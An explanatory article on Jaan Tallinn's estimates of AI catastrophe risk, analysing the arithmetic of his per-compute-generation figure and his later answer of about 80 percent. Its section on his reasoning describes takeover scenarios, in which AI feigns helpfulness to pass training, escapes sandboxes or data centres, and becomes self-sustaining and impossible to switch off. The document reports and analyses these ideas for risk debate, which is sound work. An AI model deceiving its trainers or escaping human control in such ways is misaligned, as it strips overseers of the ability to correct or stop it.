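# Jaan Tallinn's estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI

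## Who Jaan Tallinn is and what a probability of AI catastrophe measures

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype and now funds work on AI safety. In April 2023, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, he put the risk of a life-ending disaster at 1 to 50 percent for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI models. This is the risk from a single increase, assuming people have survived the earlier ones. In April 2026 he gave a different kind of estimate in an interview with the podcast Manifold. He declined to give an overall figure, but said that humanity would be about 80 percent doomed if he stopped working on the problem and spent his time dancing instead.

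People who work on AI use the term p(doom) for a person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Tallinn is unusual among those who give such estimates because he holds a large stake in Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models, and also gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it to people who want to restrain such companies.

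### From Skype to AI risk

Tallinn grew up in Soviet Estonia and ran a computer games company for ten years. He then led much of the software engineering for Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and Skype, the internet calling service, according to Chace's *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*. eBay bought Skype in 2005 for $2.5 billion. Tallinn told Manifold that in the first days after Skype's launch, he plotted its growth on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up multiply a number by the same amount, to see how many months the growth could continue before Skype ran out of people on the planet. He also gave his 2023 estimate of AI risk on a logarithmic scale, in tenfold steps.

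Tallinn became interested in AI in 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype, when he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to warn that AI could end humanity. Tallinn wrote software to put the essays in order, decided he couldn't read as fast as Yudkowsky could write, and emailed him. They met in March 2009 and talked for four hours in a San Francisco airport restaurant. Tallinn had been a sceptic until then, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He remembers testing Yudkowsky's arguments and finding no flaws. Large language models did not exist in 2009, so Tallinn came to believe in the danger through argument, before anyone could observe systems like today's.

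He gave Yudkowsky's group some money but thought that lending his name would help more, since some people would take the arguments more seriously from a founder of Skype. He persuaded the philosopher Hugh Price, and they founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, in 2012. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the physicist Max Tegmark. The centre is academic and studies many dangers, including climate change. The institute focuses on nuclear weapons and AI, and it also campaigns.

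### Investing in companies he thought dangerous

Tallinn also invested in the companies that worried him. He approached Demis Hassabis, a founder of the London laboratory DeepMind, at a conference, and became an early investor in the company and later a board member. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2021 Tallinn led the first large funding round, of $124 million, for Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and others had left OpenAI to found. Semafor reported that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard of Amodei's plans, but Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) says that Amodei went looking for investors and turned to Tallinn. By 2023 Tallinn had about 180 investments, perhaps half a dozen of them in companies doing fundamental AI research.

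Tallinn had two reasons for investing in AI companies. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn’t care". If a laboratory was going to raise money anyway, he thought it better that the money came from someone who worried about the outcome. He also wanted the companies to listen to him. He told Cognitive Revolution that he tried to hold "just enough to have a voice" and never a majority, because he did not want to speed the companies up. He said founders liked his pitch, which was that he was investing his own money and had no boss, so he was free to give up profits and would support a founder who felt uneasy about, say, a defence contract.

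The plan works only if his money replaces someone else's. If it adds to the total, or frees a less careful investor to back a rival, it speeds up the race. Tallinn saw this risk at the time. He was glad that a company with Anthropic's concern for safety would exist, but he also called its creation "proliferation", meaning one more competitor. He turned down a seat on Anthropic's board, which he thought would create a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, to take a seat.

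By April 2023 he had given up on the approach. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, complaining of people who worried in private but avoided any public step to address the worry. The response to an open letter had disappointed him. On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. Anthropic and other laboratories that Tallinn had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company's policy is not to sign petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most careful of the laboratories, but was "not sure if anyone should be" doing such work.

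Later events support his view that shareholders have limited influence. When Anthropic held back a powerful model called Mythos in 2026, Tallinn approved of the decision but told Manifold that he had played no direct part in it. He said the board had grown, each stakeholder had less influence, and things moved too fast for him to follow from Estonia. He also said he cannot make a company do something it does not want to do.

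The letter asked for six months for tactical reasons. The institute had argued internally over whether to ask for an indefinite pause. According to Chace, a short pause had two advantages: China could not plausibly overtake the United States in half a year, and if the laboratories could not agree even to that, everyone would see that competition had trapped them. Tallinn wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one, and said so when asked. He also hoped that the US government would ban models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A ceiling on training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model, fits his view that risk arrives with each tenfold increase in compute.

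### His grants

In 2025 Jaan Tallinn reported on the forum LessWrong that his donations had funded $51 million in grants in 2024. He had promised $42 million, which he calculated as 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. That completed a five-year pledge, but he has continued to give. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses the judgements of outside evaluators to propose grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations for Tallinn's money, well above the $10 to $20 million the fund had expected. Almost $10 million of this was in matching pledges, which depend on other donors giving too.

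MIRI was listed to receive $1.6 million. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, was listed to receive $2.0 million, and METR, which tests what AI models can do, about $550,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated a total of $20 to $40 million for 2026, with recommendations due in the autumn. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, as well as constructive projects such as AI for healthcare.

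### How his interests could colour his figures

Tallinn's stake in Anthropic is now worth about $18 billion, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*. That figure is second-hand. In April 2026 an interviewer suggested $10 billion, based on an AI model's guess, and Tallinn did not confirm it. Either figure is far larger than his annual giving. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, put the company's value at $1.27 trillion at the close of its first day on the stock exchange, 19 November 2026.

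Money on this scale could push his estimates down or up. Tallinn himself named financial interest as the most obvious reason why people dismiss the risk, citing Upton Sinclair's remark about the man whose job depends on not understanding something. But an investor could also gain from warning about AI. When Tallinn called for a halt to AI training in a BBC interview in December 2026, the BBC noted that some people see calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, and that others see stark predictions as hype for the product (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). His proposal would spare Anthropic's current products, because existing models could stay in use during the halt. However, he was warning about AI for a decade before Anthropic existed, and a halt would stop the company from training the models that its investors are presumably paying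 for, so greed is a poor explanation of where his belief came from. It is harder to tell whether wealth has since changed how strongly he states it.

His advocacy is more likely to have influenced his estimates. A campaigner has reason to choose numbers for their effect, and Tallinn has said that he avoids stating an overall p(doom) partly because he fears a self-fulfilling prophecy. The letter is a loose precedent, since its demands fell short of what he wanted. But he was open about that, and a range as wide as "1 to 50 percent" would be an odd choice for persuading people.

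Tallinn told Manifold that he mostly defers to *AI 2027* and others in the same community on when very powerful AI will arrive. He also helps fund that work. This is no sign of bad faith, since donors naturally fund people they find convincing, but it makes agreement between Tallinn and his grantees weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

### What p(doom) measures

A p(doom) is a subjective probability of AI catastrophe: it expresses how confident one person is that it will happen, given what they know and believe. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a car accident by counting past accidents, but AI catastrophe has never happened, so there are no past cases to count. Someone who says 20 percent is as confident of catastrophe as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in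 September 2026, calls p(doom) a best guess and adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has given an estimate of 10 to 20 percent, says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

A person's subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with each other. The probability of extinction cannot exceed the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, and the probability of a disaster by 2036 cannot exceed that of the same disaster by 2100. But there is no good way to test these probabilities against events. If one person gives a 10 percent chance of disaster in the next decade and another gives 1 percent, they assign 90 percent and 99 percent to a safe decade, so a safe decade would favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.1. The reasons behind a p(doom) therefore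 matter more than its record so far.

Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. People also differ, often without saying so, in the period they have in mind and in what they assume. A probability that depends on an assumption is called a conditional probability. The probability of A, assuming B is true, is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). This is the share of the possible futures with B in which A also happens.

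An invented example shows how much honest answers can differ. Maria, a researcher, thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI development stays on its present course and a 20 percent chance that governments slow it down. She holds the following beliefs.

| Event and period | On the present course | With a slowdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2036 | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 25% | 5% | 21% |
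| Extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 | 50% | 10% | 42% |

Each overall figure is the average of the two before it, weighted by how likely Maria thinks each course is. The last row, for example, is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent. If a journalist asks her for the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, she says 5 percent. If another asks for her p(doom) this century, she says 42 percent. At a hearing on whether to slow AI down, she says the present course carries a 50 percent risk. Her views are the same each time, but a newspaper that printed the three answers side by side could make her look confused or dishonest.

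Subtracting 10 from 50 may also give the wrong figure for the benefit of a slowdown. For example, governments might agree to a slowdown only after a frightening accident. Slowdowns would then tend to happen in futures where AI had already proved hard to control, and the 40-point gap would understate how much slowing down reduces the risk.

Tallinn's own statements vary along the same lines. Dina reported that in the BBC interview he predicted "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep control of AI. He didn't say how likely he thinks people are to lose control, so his prediction doesn't give an overall p(doom). His answer of 80 percent assumes his own withdrawal and has no date. The 2023 estimate has no date either, and converting it into a risk by a given year requires knowing how quickly the tenfold increases in compute arrive and how many are still to come.

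## The 2023 estimate: 1 to 50 percent for each tenfold increase in compute

In the 2023 interview, Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, asked Tallinn for the odds of a serious catastrophe in the next two, five or ten years. Tallinn instead gave a 1 to 50 percent risk of a life-ending disaster per generation, meaning each tenfold increase in training compute. He estimated that generations were arriving every 6 to 18 months and that the world could probably fit in 5 or 6 more before it ran out of computing power. For a single figure, he took the geometric mean of 1 and 50 percent, which he gave as 7 percent. He concluded that after those 5 or 6 generations "we are more likely dead than not".

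The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, here √(1 × 50) ≈ 7.1. It is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale because 7.1 is about seven times 1, and 50 is about seven times 7.1. People often use it to pick a middle value when a guess covers a very wide range.

The podcast's episode page, *E16* (2023), dates the interview to 13 April, a month after the release of GPT-4. The same recording also appeared on another podcast, as the Future of Life Institute's *Special*, so the figure in both episodes is a single estimate.

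### His judgement of GPT-4

Labenz asked whether humanity had just survived a 7 percent risk of extinction when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Tallinn admitted that hindsight made him want to say no. But he decided that it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1 percent beforehand, given what he knew about GPT-3 and how little he had seen of GPT-4's training. So he defended the bottom of his range for GPT-4 but did not insist on 7 percent.

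GPT-4 did no such harm, but this doesn't show that he was wrong, because a probability describes what someone knew at the time. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares GPT-4 with the first nuclear test in 1945. Physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Three of them found this very unlikely but still called for further work in their report. The people who went ahead with the test did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Häggström finds similar wording in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, where the company concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that more research was needed.

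The comparison supports Tallinn only in part. A developer who writes that a model "probably" cannot copy itself allows some chance that it can. But to kill everyone, a model with that ability would also need a motive and would have to overcome people's efforts to stop it. Someone could have given GPT-4 a 5 percent chance of having the ability and still put the risk of extinction well under 1 percent.

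### Do 5 or 6 generations make death more likely than not?

Tallinn did not explain how he got from 7 percent to "more likely dead than not". A calculation on his figures, which he did not make himself, gives a lower answer. If the per-generation risk is p, the chance of surviving one generation is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The cumulative risk, meaning the probability that disaster has happened by the end of n generations, is therefore

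1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 7 percent, this comes to 30 percent after five generations and 35 percent after six. It passes 50 percent after ten. Adding up the risks overstates the total, because the world can end only once, but still gives only 35 to 42 percent. For the total to reach 50 percent in five or six generations, the risk per generation would have to be 11 to 13 percent.

He may have misjudged the sum while talking. But other remarks in the interview suggest that 7 percent was too low for what he believed. He said that if the world can't constrain the large training experiments and slow them down, "then we're just going to die", and called this a fairly confident prediction. Later he said that without a pause, one of the big laboratories would destroy the world. If "fairly confident" means about 90 percent, the risk in each of 5 or 6 generations would have to be 32 to 37 percent, which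 is inside his range but far above its geometric mean.

Another reason to use a number higher than 7 percent is that 7 percent is a geometric mean. Someone unsure of a risk should calculate with its average over all the values they consider possible, which is usually higher than the geometric mean. Suppose Tallinn's belief is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 50 percent, so that he considers a risk between 1 and 2 percent as likely as one between 25 and 50 percent. The average would then be (0.50 − 0.01) / ln 50, or about 12.5 percent. It is higher than 7 percent because 50 is much further above 7 than 1 is below it.

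Whether 12.5 percent is enough to support his conclusion depends on what he was unsure about. He may have meant that each generation has its own risk, drawn separately from the range. Or he may have meant that a single unknown rate applies to all of them, because building ever larger models is either quite safe or very dangerous and nobody yet knows which.

| Per-generation risk | After 5 generations | After 6 generations | Generations needed to pass one half |
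|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 69 |
| 7% | 30% | 35% | 10 |
| 50% | 97% | 98% | 2 |
| Spread from 1% to 50%, drawn afresh each time | 49% | 55% | 6 |
| Spread from 1% to 50%, one unknown rate for all | 40% | 43% | 9 |

A simpler case shows why the last two rows differ. Suppose there are two generations, and the risk in each is equally likely to be zero or 50 percent. If each generation's risk is drawn separately, the average risk is 25 percent each time, and the chance of surviving both is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent. If one rate applies to both, half of the possible worlds are safe and the other half survive with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent, so the overall chance of surviving both is 62.5 percent. The average risk in the first generation is the same in both cases, but a fixed rate concentrates the danger in the worlds with the 50 percent rate. Many of those worlds end in the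 first generation, so fewer are left to end in the second.

Tallinn called 1 to 50 percent his "uncertainty range" when he discussed GPT-4, which sounds more like doubt about one underlying rate than a claim that the risk differs between generations. Six generations are just enough to support his conclusion if he thought the risk differs, but not quite enough if he meant a single rate.

### One risk per generation, or one for each laboratory?

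His conclusion is easier to defend if the risk applies to every large training run. He first gave the estimate "per generation", but almost half an hour later said that "each training imposes some risk" and repeated the 1 to 50 percent. He counted three groups in the first tier at the time: OpenAI, Anthropic, and DeepMind together with Google. If each of them trains one model per generation, and each run carries a 7 percent risk, the risk per generation is about 20 percent. The cumulative risk then passes 50 percent in the fourth generation and reaches 66 percent after five generations and 73 percent after six.

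This treats the three runs as independent, which they surely are not. The laboratories use similar methods on similar data, so if the first model of a given size is harmless, its rivals' models probably will be too. The second and third runs would add some risk, since one company may be more careless than another, but much less than the first. Tallinn called Anthropic's stronger safety culture a second-order effect compared with the size of the risk that all the laboratories were taking.

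Häggström applies the same arithmetic to individual releases. He points out that if someone might accept a 2 percent risk for one new model, the same reasoning would justify the next model and every rival's. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. He says that nobody has reliable estimates of the risk from a new model, so the 2 percent is only an illustration.

### Is the risk the same each time?

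Assuming the same risk for each tenfold increase makes calculation easier, but it is hard to believe. In the London Futurists interview that Chace describes, Tallinn asked how likely it was that GPT-5, rather than human researchers, would develop GPT-6. If the main danger begins when AI takes over AI research, earlier generations should be fairly safe and later ones much more dangerous. Tallinn told Cognitive Revolution that experiments with ChaosGPT, an AI agent given destructive goals, were useful while models were weak but might not be safe at all with GPT-6.

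If the risk starts at 1 percent and doubles with each generation, the six generations carry risks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 percent, all within his range. The cumulative risk is 28 percent after five generations and 51 percent after six. Tallinn's conclusion is barely correct in this case, and almost half of the cumulative risk comes from the final generation.

Tallinn allowed that the risk could also fall if people learn to make training safer faster than models become dangerous. Labenz had mentioned some early research, such as training a model from the start on text that people approve of instead of correcting it afterwards. Tallinn was certain that this would not guarantee safety in the long run, but thought it might lower the risk enough for one more generation of models. He was also interested in tests at every stage of a training run. The 1 to 50 percent estimate therefore applies to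 training as laboratories did it in 2023, and better methods would be a reason to revise it.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Outsiders can observe the use of compute, because training a large model takes so much electricity and so many chips that few organisations can do it and governments can see them doing it. Tallinn compared this to the enrichment of uranium. Compute is less reliable as a measure of what a model can do, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less calculation. Labenz mentioned a recent technique that saved about half. Barten and Meindertsma, two campaigners who want governments to stop the training of models more capable than GPT-4, would therefore adjust any limit on compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve quickly, a threefold increase in compute could carry the danger that Tallinn assigned to a tenfold one.

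Some of the danger also comes after training. Labenz noted that the first version of BabyAGI, a program that turns a language model into a simple agent, had only 105 lines of code. Tallinn expected models of GPT-4's level to keep improving even if nobody trained a larger one. As chips get cheaper, more people can also train models that only the leaders could train before. He guessed, "pulling out of thin air", that about a dozen organisations would be able to train a model of the next size within two years. If his figure for each tenfold increase is right, counting only the increases at the frontier probably understates the total risk, because it leaves all of this out.

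### How many generations are left?

Without a limit on scaling, any constant risk per tenfold increase would eventually add up to a near certainty. Tallinn said that there are "only so many 10x-ings you can do" and guessed that the number was five or six. Six would mean a million times the compute of GPT-4. He said that training runs at the time cost several hundred million dollars. Even starting from $100 million, a training run at 2023 prices would cost $10 trillion after five more tenfold increases and $100 trillion after six, which is roughly what the world produces in a year. So he was either counting on much cheaper computing or allowing for too many increases. With only three or four, a 7 percent risk for each adds up to about 20 to 25 percent.

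By his timing, the series would end between October 2025 (five generations of 6 months each) and April 2032 (six generations of 18 months each). The laboratories did not pause in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) says the institute's 2023 letter "was not heeded".

The fast end of the range, 6 months per generation, has already proved wrong. At that pace, training compute would have grown about 20 million times between April 2023 and December 2026, and one training run would cost about $2,000 trillion at 2023 prices, far more than cheaper chips could offset. At 18 months per generation, compute would have grown about 270 times, or 2.4 generations, and a run would cost about $27 billion at 2023 prices, less with newer chips. OpenAI has not published the compute it used for GPT-4, so outsiders can't count the generations since then exactly, but about two is a reasonable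 estimate and more than three would be surprising. By Tallinn's own figures, perhaps three or four generations remain.

### What survival teaches

Every safe generation is some evidence that the risk is low, because it is about twice as likely at a rate of 1 percent as at a rate of 50 percent. For someone who initially spread their belief evenly on the logarithmic scale and thinks one rate applies to every generation, the average risk for the next generation drops from 12.5 percent to about 10.7 percent after one safe generation and 9.2 percent after two. With three or four generations still to come, that person should now expect a cumulative risk of 23 to 28 percent, down from 40 to 43 percent in April 2023. Having fewer generations left would by itself have lowered the figure to between 29 and 35 percent, and the evidence from two safe generations explains the rest of the drop.

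Survival is much weaker evidence of safety if the risk is rising. In the doubling example, the first two generations had a 97 percent chance of passing safely, so it is not reassuring that they did. Four more generations would still carry a risk of about 50 percent. The disagreement over whether the risk is rising now matters more than the choice of average. Tallinn's worry about AI that develops AI points to a rising risk. According to the institute's statement, Anthropic itself warned in June 2026 about AI systems improving themselves and urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing.

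### "Less than 1 percent": his remark about laboratory staff

About a month after the interview, Tallinn said he had not met anyone in the AI labs who would say that the risk was "less than 1% of blowing up the planet", and that people should know their lives were being risked. Campaigners still quote the remark. This is the fullest version, which ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* dates to May 2023.

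He did not say in that sentence what would do the blowing up, and editors have filled the gap differently. Barten and Meindertsma insert "from training a next-generation model" in square brackets, while the campaign page *AI moratorium is necessary to avoid extinction* inserts "from a large-scale AI experiment". Both are plausible, since 1 percent was the bottom of his own range for a generation. But the sentence could also refer to the total risk from AI, which would be a weaker claim about each model. A 1 percent risk per generation adds up to about 6 percent over six generations, so a person could believe the total risk was 4 percent and still put the risk from each model below 1 percent.

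On either reading, the remark is hearsay about what other people had not said to Tallinn, and he did not say whom he had asked or how many. Someone who had never thought of a figure would fit his description as well as someone who had settled on 10 percent. People who disagreed may also have kept quiet in front of an investor known for his fears. "The laboratories" must mean a small group, because Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, was publicly dismissing the danger. Tallinn had contrasted him in April with the leaders of the frontier companies.

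Later reporting makes the remark more believable but doesn't confirm it. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that a p(doom) of 10 percent inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. That figure is for the overall risk. Spread evenly over 5 or 6 generations of models, it is about 2 percent for each, so a researcher who held it would have refused to say "less than 1 percent" about the next model. Axios compares the 10 percent to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from the next generation of aircraft, which treats the overall risk as a risk per generation and makes the researchers sound about five times as worried as they are.

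## Why he thinks the risk is high, and his 2026 answer of about 80 percent

Tallinn's estimates rest on the argument that people could lose control of the future to AI. He argues that people run the planet because they are more intelligent than other species. AI companies are trying to build systems more intelligent than people, using training methods that don't let them choose the systems' goals. Competition pushes the companies to give AI more work, including building better AI. Tallinn fears that this will end in self-sustaining AI, which can maintain and improve itself and its infrastructure without human help, and which people can no longer switch off.

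### Intelligence and control

In 2023 Tallinn told Cognitive Revolution that humans, not chimpanzees, determine the future, but that people were "working furiously to get rid of that advantage". A more capable AI could do to people what people have done to many other species, even if it were not conscious. Tallinn thinks it is a mistake to expect AI to become conscious as it improves and then join society as a new kind of person, a view he often encounters in Asia.

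The history of humans and other animals is good evidence that intelligence can bring control. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people build AI systems, test them and decide when to release them, and chimpanzees did none of this with humans.

The argument also depends on AI overtaking people. In 2023 Tallinn said that the world was starting to see the shape of a cliff through the fog, but that it could still be a mirage. By April 2026 he was willing to bet that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would be enough. That September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". There is much more evidence for this part of the argument now than when Tallinn accepted it in 2009.

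### Training selects behaviour, not motives

In the 1980s, developers interviewed experts and wrote their rules into programs by hand, so they knew why a program did what it did. Developers now train a neural network on huge amounts of data and then correct the behaviour they don't like. Tallinn calls this "summon and tame" and expects it to work only while the models are weak.

Corrections of this kind depend on what a model does. One model might aim to help its users, while another aims to be released and gives helpful answers in order to pass the tests. Both would give the same answers in training, so training could produce either. Tallinn said that developers are in effect picking a random mind from all those that behave in the right way. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for having children but gave them desires that tended to lead to children at the time. With contraception,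 people can now satisfy some of those desires without having children.

Training does shape behaviour, but "random" is too strong a word for a model's motives. Models learn from human writing and developers test them in many situations, so some motives are surely more likely than others. Researchers are also trying to work out a model's motives from its inner workings, and Tallinn wanted a pause partly to give them time. He has not shown that dangerous motives will be common, but he argues that nobody can rule it out.

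He made a similar argument in Manifold's interview *Jaan Tallinn* (2 May 2024). A model's training text contains a lot about computer security, perhaps enough to help the model break out of its data centre during training. Tallinn called this pure speculation but said that no one could rule it out.

### Handing AI research to AI

Anyone who delegates a decision gives up some control over the result. Tallinn thinks AI development is the most dangerous thing to delegate. If AI becomes better at it than any human researcher, AI will build the most capable systems on the planet without human help, and possibly without consulting people first.

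He also expects AI development to accelerate. AI already writes some of the software for training the next models and helps design their chips. Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that any process that feeds back into its own speed grows exponentially, as an epidemic does. AI capability would grow this way if its rate of progress were proportional to its current level.

But feedback can also produce growth that is slower than exponential. If improvements become harder to find, so that the rate of progress rises only with the square root of C, C eventually grows with the square of time. That is still fast, but it gives people more time to react. Tallinn's examples show that the feedback exists but don't establish how strong it is.

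People inside the companies take the possibility seriously. Booth (2025) reported in *'Ultimate risk'* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, thinks humanity will have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves. According to Dina, Tallinn said a year later that AI was already helping to build more AI, and added that "process needs to stop". Companies have clearly begun to delegate AI research to AI systems, but the claim that they will delegate all of it is a forecast.

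### Competition and economic pressure

A company that fears this outcome may still feel unable to stop. Tallinn told Manifold that if it slows down alone, it drops out of the race and the others carry on. Demis Hassabis once hoped that DeepMind could build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. Tallinn said this plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI joined the race and nobody could stay far ahead. He estimated that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and training, and less than $1 billion on safety, though he said it was hard to decide what counts as safety.

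When people find self-improving AI hard to imagine, Tallinn asks them to think of a company that automates one job after another until it has replaced even its chief executive. The company then goes on developing AI with nobody in it. He thinks the whole economy could be automated in the same way. Robots would build data centres, which would outcompete farms for land because AI doesn't need food. As more people lost their jobs, there would be less economic reason to serve them.

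There is good evidence for the race. Anthropic's Jack Clark has urged the industry to slow down but named international competition as a barrier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. But companies have more freedom than Tallinn's account implies. Tallinn himself called Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos the first serious counterexample to his view that companies won't restrain themselves. In November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also delayed the start of training on its next model, according to Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* (2026).

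Tallinn's prediction that AI will take over the economy is almost entirely extrapolation. Owners, courts and voters would have to allow it, at least until robots replaced the police and armies that enforce the law, as they do in his scenario. In 2023 he was much less sure that economic pressure would displace people. He told Cognitive Revolution that he had "a lot of confusion" about how the economy works, that some jobs exist mainly to make the boss feel important, and that regulation might prevent AI from changing much. He was talking about the models of the time, but those obstacles would slow stronger models too.

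### When people can no longer pull the plug

People can switch AI off today because it can't build or repair the things it runs on. To explain why this might change, Tallinn compares AI to COVID, which is still spreading despite the world's efforts to stop it. An AI that could run its own power supply and factories would be at least as hard to remove. It might not even need to trade with people, just as people don't trade with ants.

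The comparison is slightly off, because the virus still needs people to live in. The virus better illustrates something that people can't get rid of even though it depends on them. An AI like that would be dangerous long before it could sustain itself.

Tallinn said that models had already escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. The last step, running a chip factory, is far harder than escaping from a sandbox and has the least evidence behind it. Tallinn himself called the robot economy "probably not very likely" as a detailed scenario, because it involves too many steps.

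### Yann LeCun's objections

Chace describes the debate over AI risk in 2023 as a struggle between "Jaan and Yann". Yann LeCun was confident that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was far off. Tallinn said he knew of no valid argument for this. According to Tallinn, LeCun also argued that AI would not pursue goals of its own, and that nobody would be stupid enough to give it bad goals or a drive to preserve itself.

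Tallinn replied that people certainly would, and pointed to the destructive goals someone had given ChaosGPT. He is right that someone will try, but ChaosGPT was too weak to do any harm. A stronger agent would have to get past people and other AI systems working to stop it, so LeCun could still be right that people would win, even if he is wrong about human nature.

Tallinn told Manifold in 2026 that LeCun seemed to have moved from dismissing all risk to saying that nothing bad would happen for about five years, though he added that he didn't know LeCun's latest position. He also suggested that some sceptics had built a brand around dismissing the danger, and that this had become part of their identity. That might explain why they won't change their minds, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

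### Could people keep control?

A more modest objection is that people will notice in time if AI becomes dangerous. Tallinn partly accepts this. He said that before there is an AI nobody can stop, there may be one that can just barely sustain itself or do massive damage, and is tempted to try. If it tried and failed, people would have a warning. In 2024 he thought the most plausible warning would be an AI hacking its way out of a data centre.

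He has also proposed a way to keep humans able to shut AI down. Biologists can make a synthetic organism depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, so that it dies if it escapes. Tallinn told Manifold that AI chips could similarly shut down unless they kept receiving signed codes, though he said this was only a sketch.

The companies hope to use more powerful models to find ways of making later models safe, according to Fortune (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued for this approach, but he also called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured slowing down. In 2023, Tallinn thought Anthropic's plan to study safety on the newest models made a lot of sense, but he questioned how many generations of models the company could train before one went wrong. He has since added that safety research speeds up the race, because developers who understand a model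 better can also make it more capable.

Institutions might adapt too, and Tallinn himself gives the best examples. Companies could probably have made money from human cloning, but the world decided against it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought that nuclear weapons would lead the world to grief, but so far people have survived them. Tallinn replies that they survived because many people worked hard to stop the weapons from spreading.

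He doubts that governments are making a similar effort now. The US government has the most power over AI, he said, but much of its economic advantage comes from the companies it would have to restrain. China's leaders say sensible things, but he can't tell what is behind them. He described the rest of the world as "asleep at the wheel". By December 2026 he thought governments were more aware of the danger but had done little about it, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026).

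### How likely is the whole chain?

Each step in the argument can be likely even if all five together are much less likely. If someone gives each step a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. To reach 80 percent, they would need to be about 96 percent sure of each step. That much confidence is hard to justify for the later steps, which are mostly extrapolation.

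Tallinn says disaster could also come through "shortcuts", in which AI becomes self-sustaining without first taking over the economy, or from people who deliberately use AI to cause destruction. Each additional route raises the total probability of disaster. He prefers not to describe any of them in detail, because every added detail makes a scenario less probable.

That is correct as a matter of probability, but it makes his argument hard to test. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains that people who warn of extinction don't say precisely what the hazard is. He prefers a standard formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. Tallinn's single percentage combines the chance that dangerous AI appears with the chance that people fail to survive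 it. Someone who thinks the first is 90 percent and the second 10 percent gets 9 percent, and so does someone who thinks the reverse, though the two would want very different policies.

### What he said in April 2026

Tallinn recorded his latest Manifold interview in late April 2026, and the podcast published it on 21 May as *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* (2026). Asked for his p(doom), he said that he tries not to be very explicit about it, because he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy or, if he could still do something to lower the risk, sabotage his own efforts by naming a number. He then imagined no longer dealing with AI risk at all and spending his time dancing. In that world, he said, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something".

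His worry about prophecies makes sense, because the risk depends partly on what people do about it. People may give up if they hear that disaster is almost certain, which makes it more likely, or not bother to act if they hear that the risk is small. An estimate of what happens if he stops is safer in this respect, because it gives people a reason to keep working. But he withholds his overall figure because of the effect it might have, so his silence isn't a sign that the figure is especially high or low.

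### What 80 percent implies

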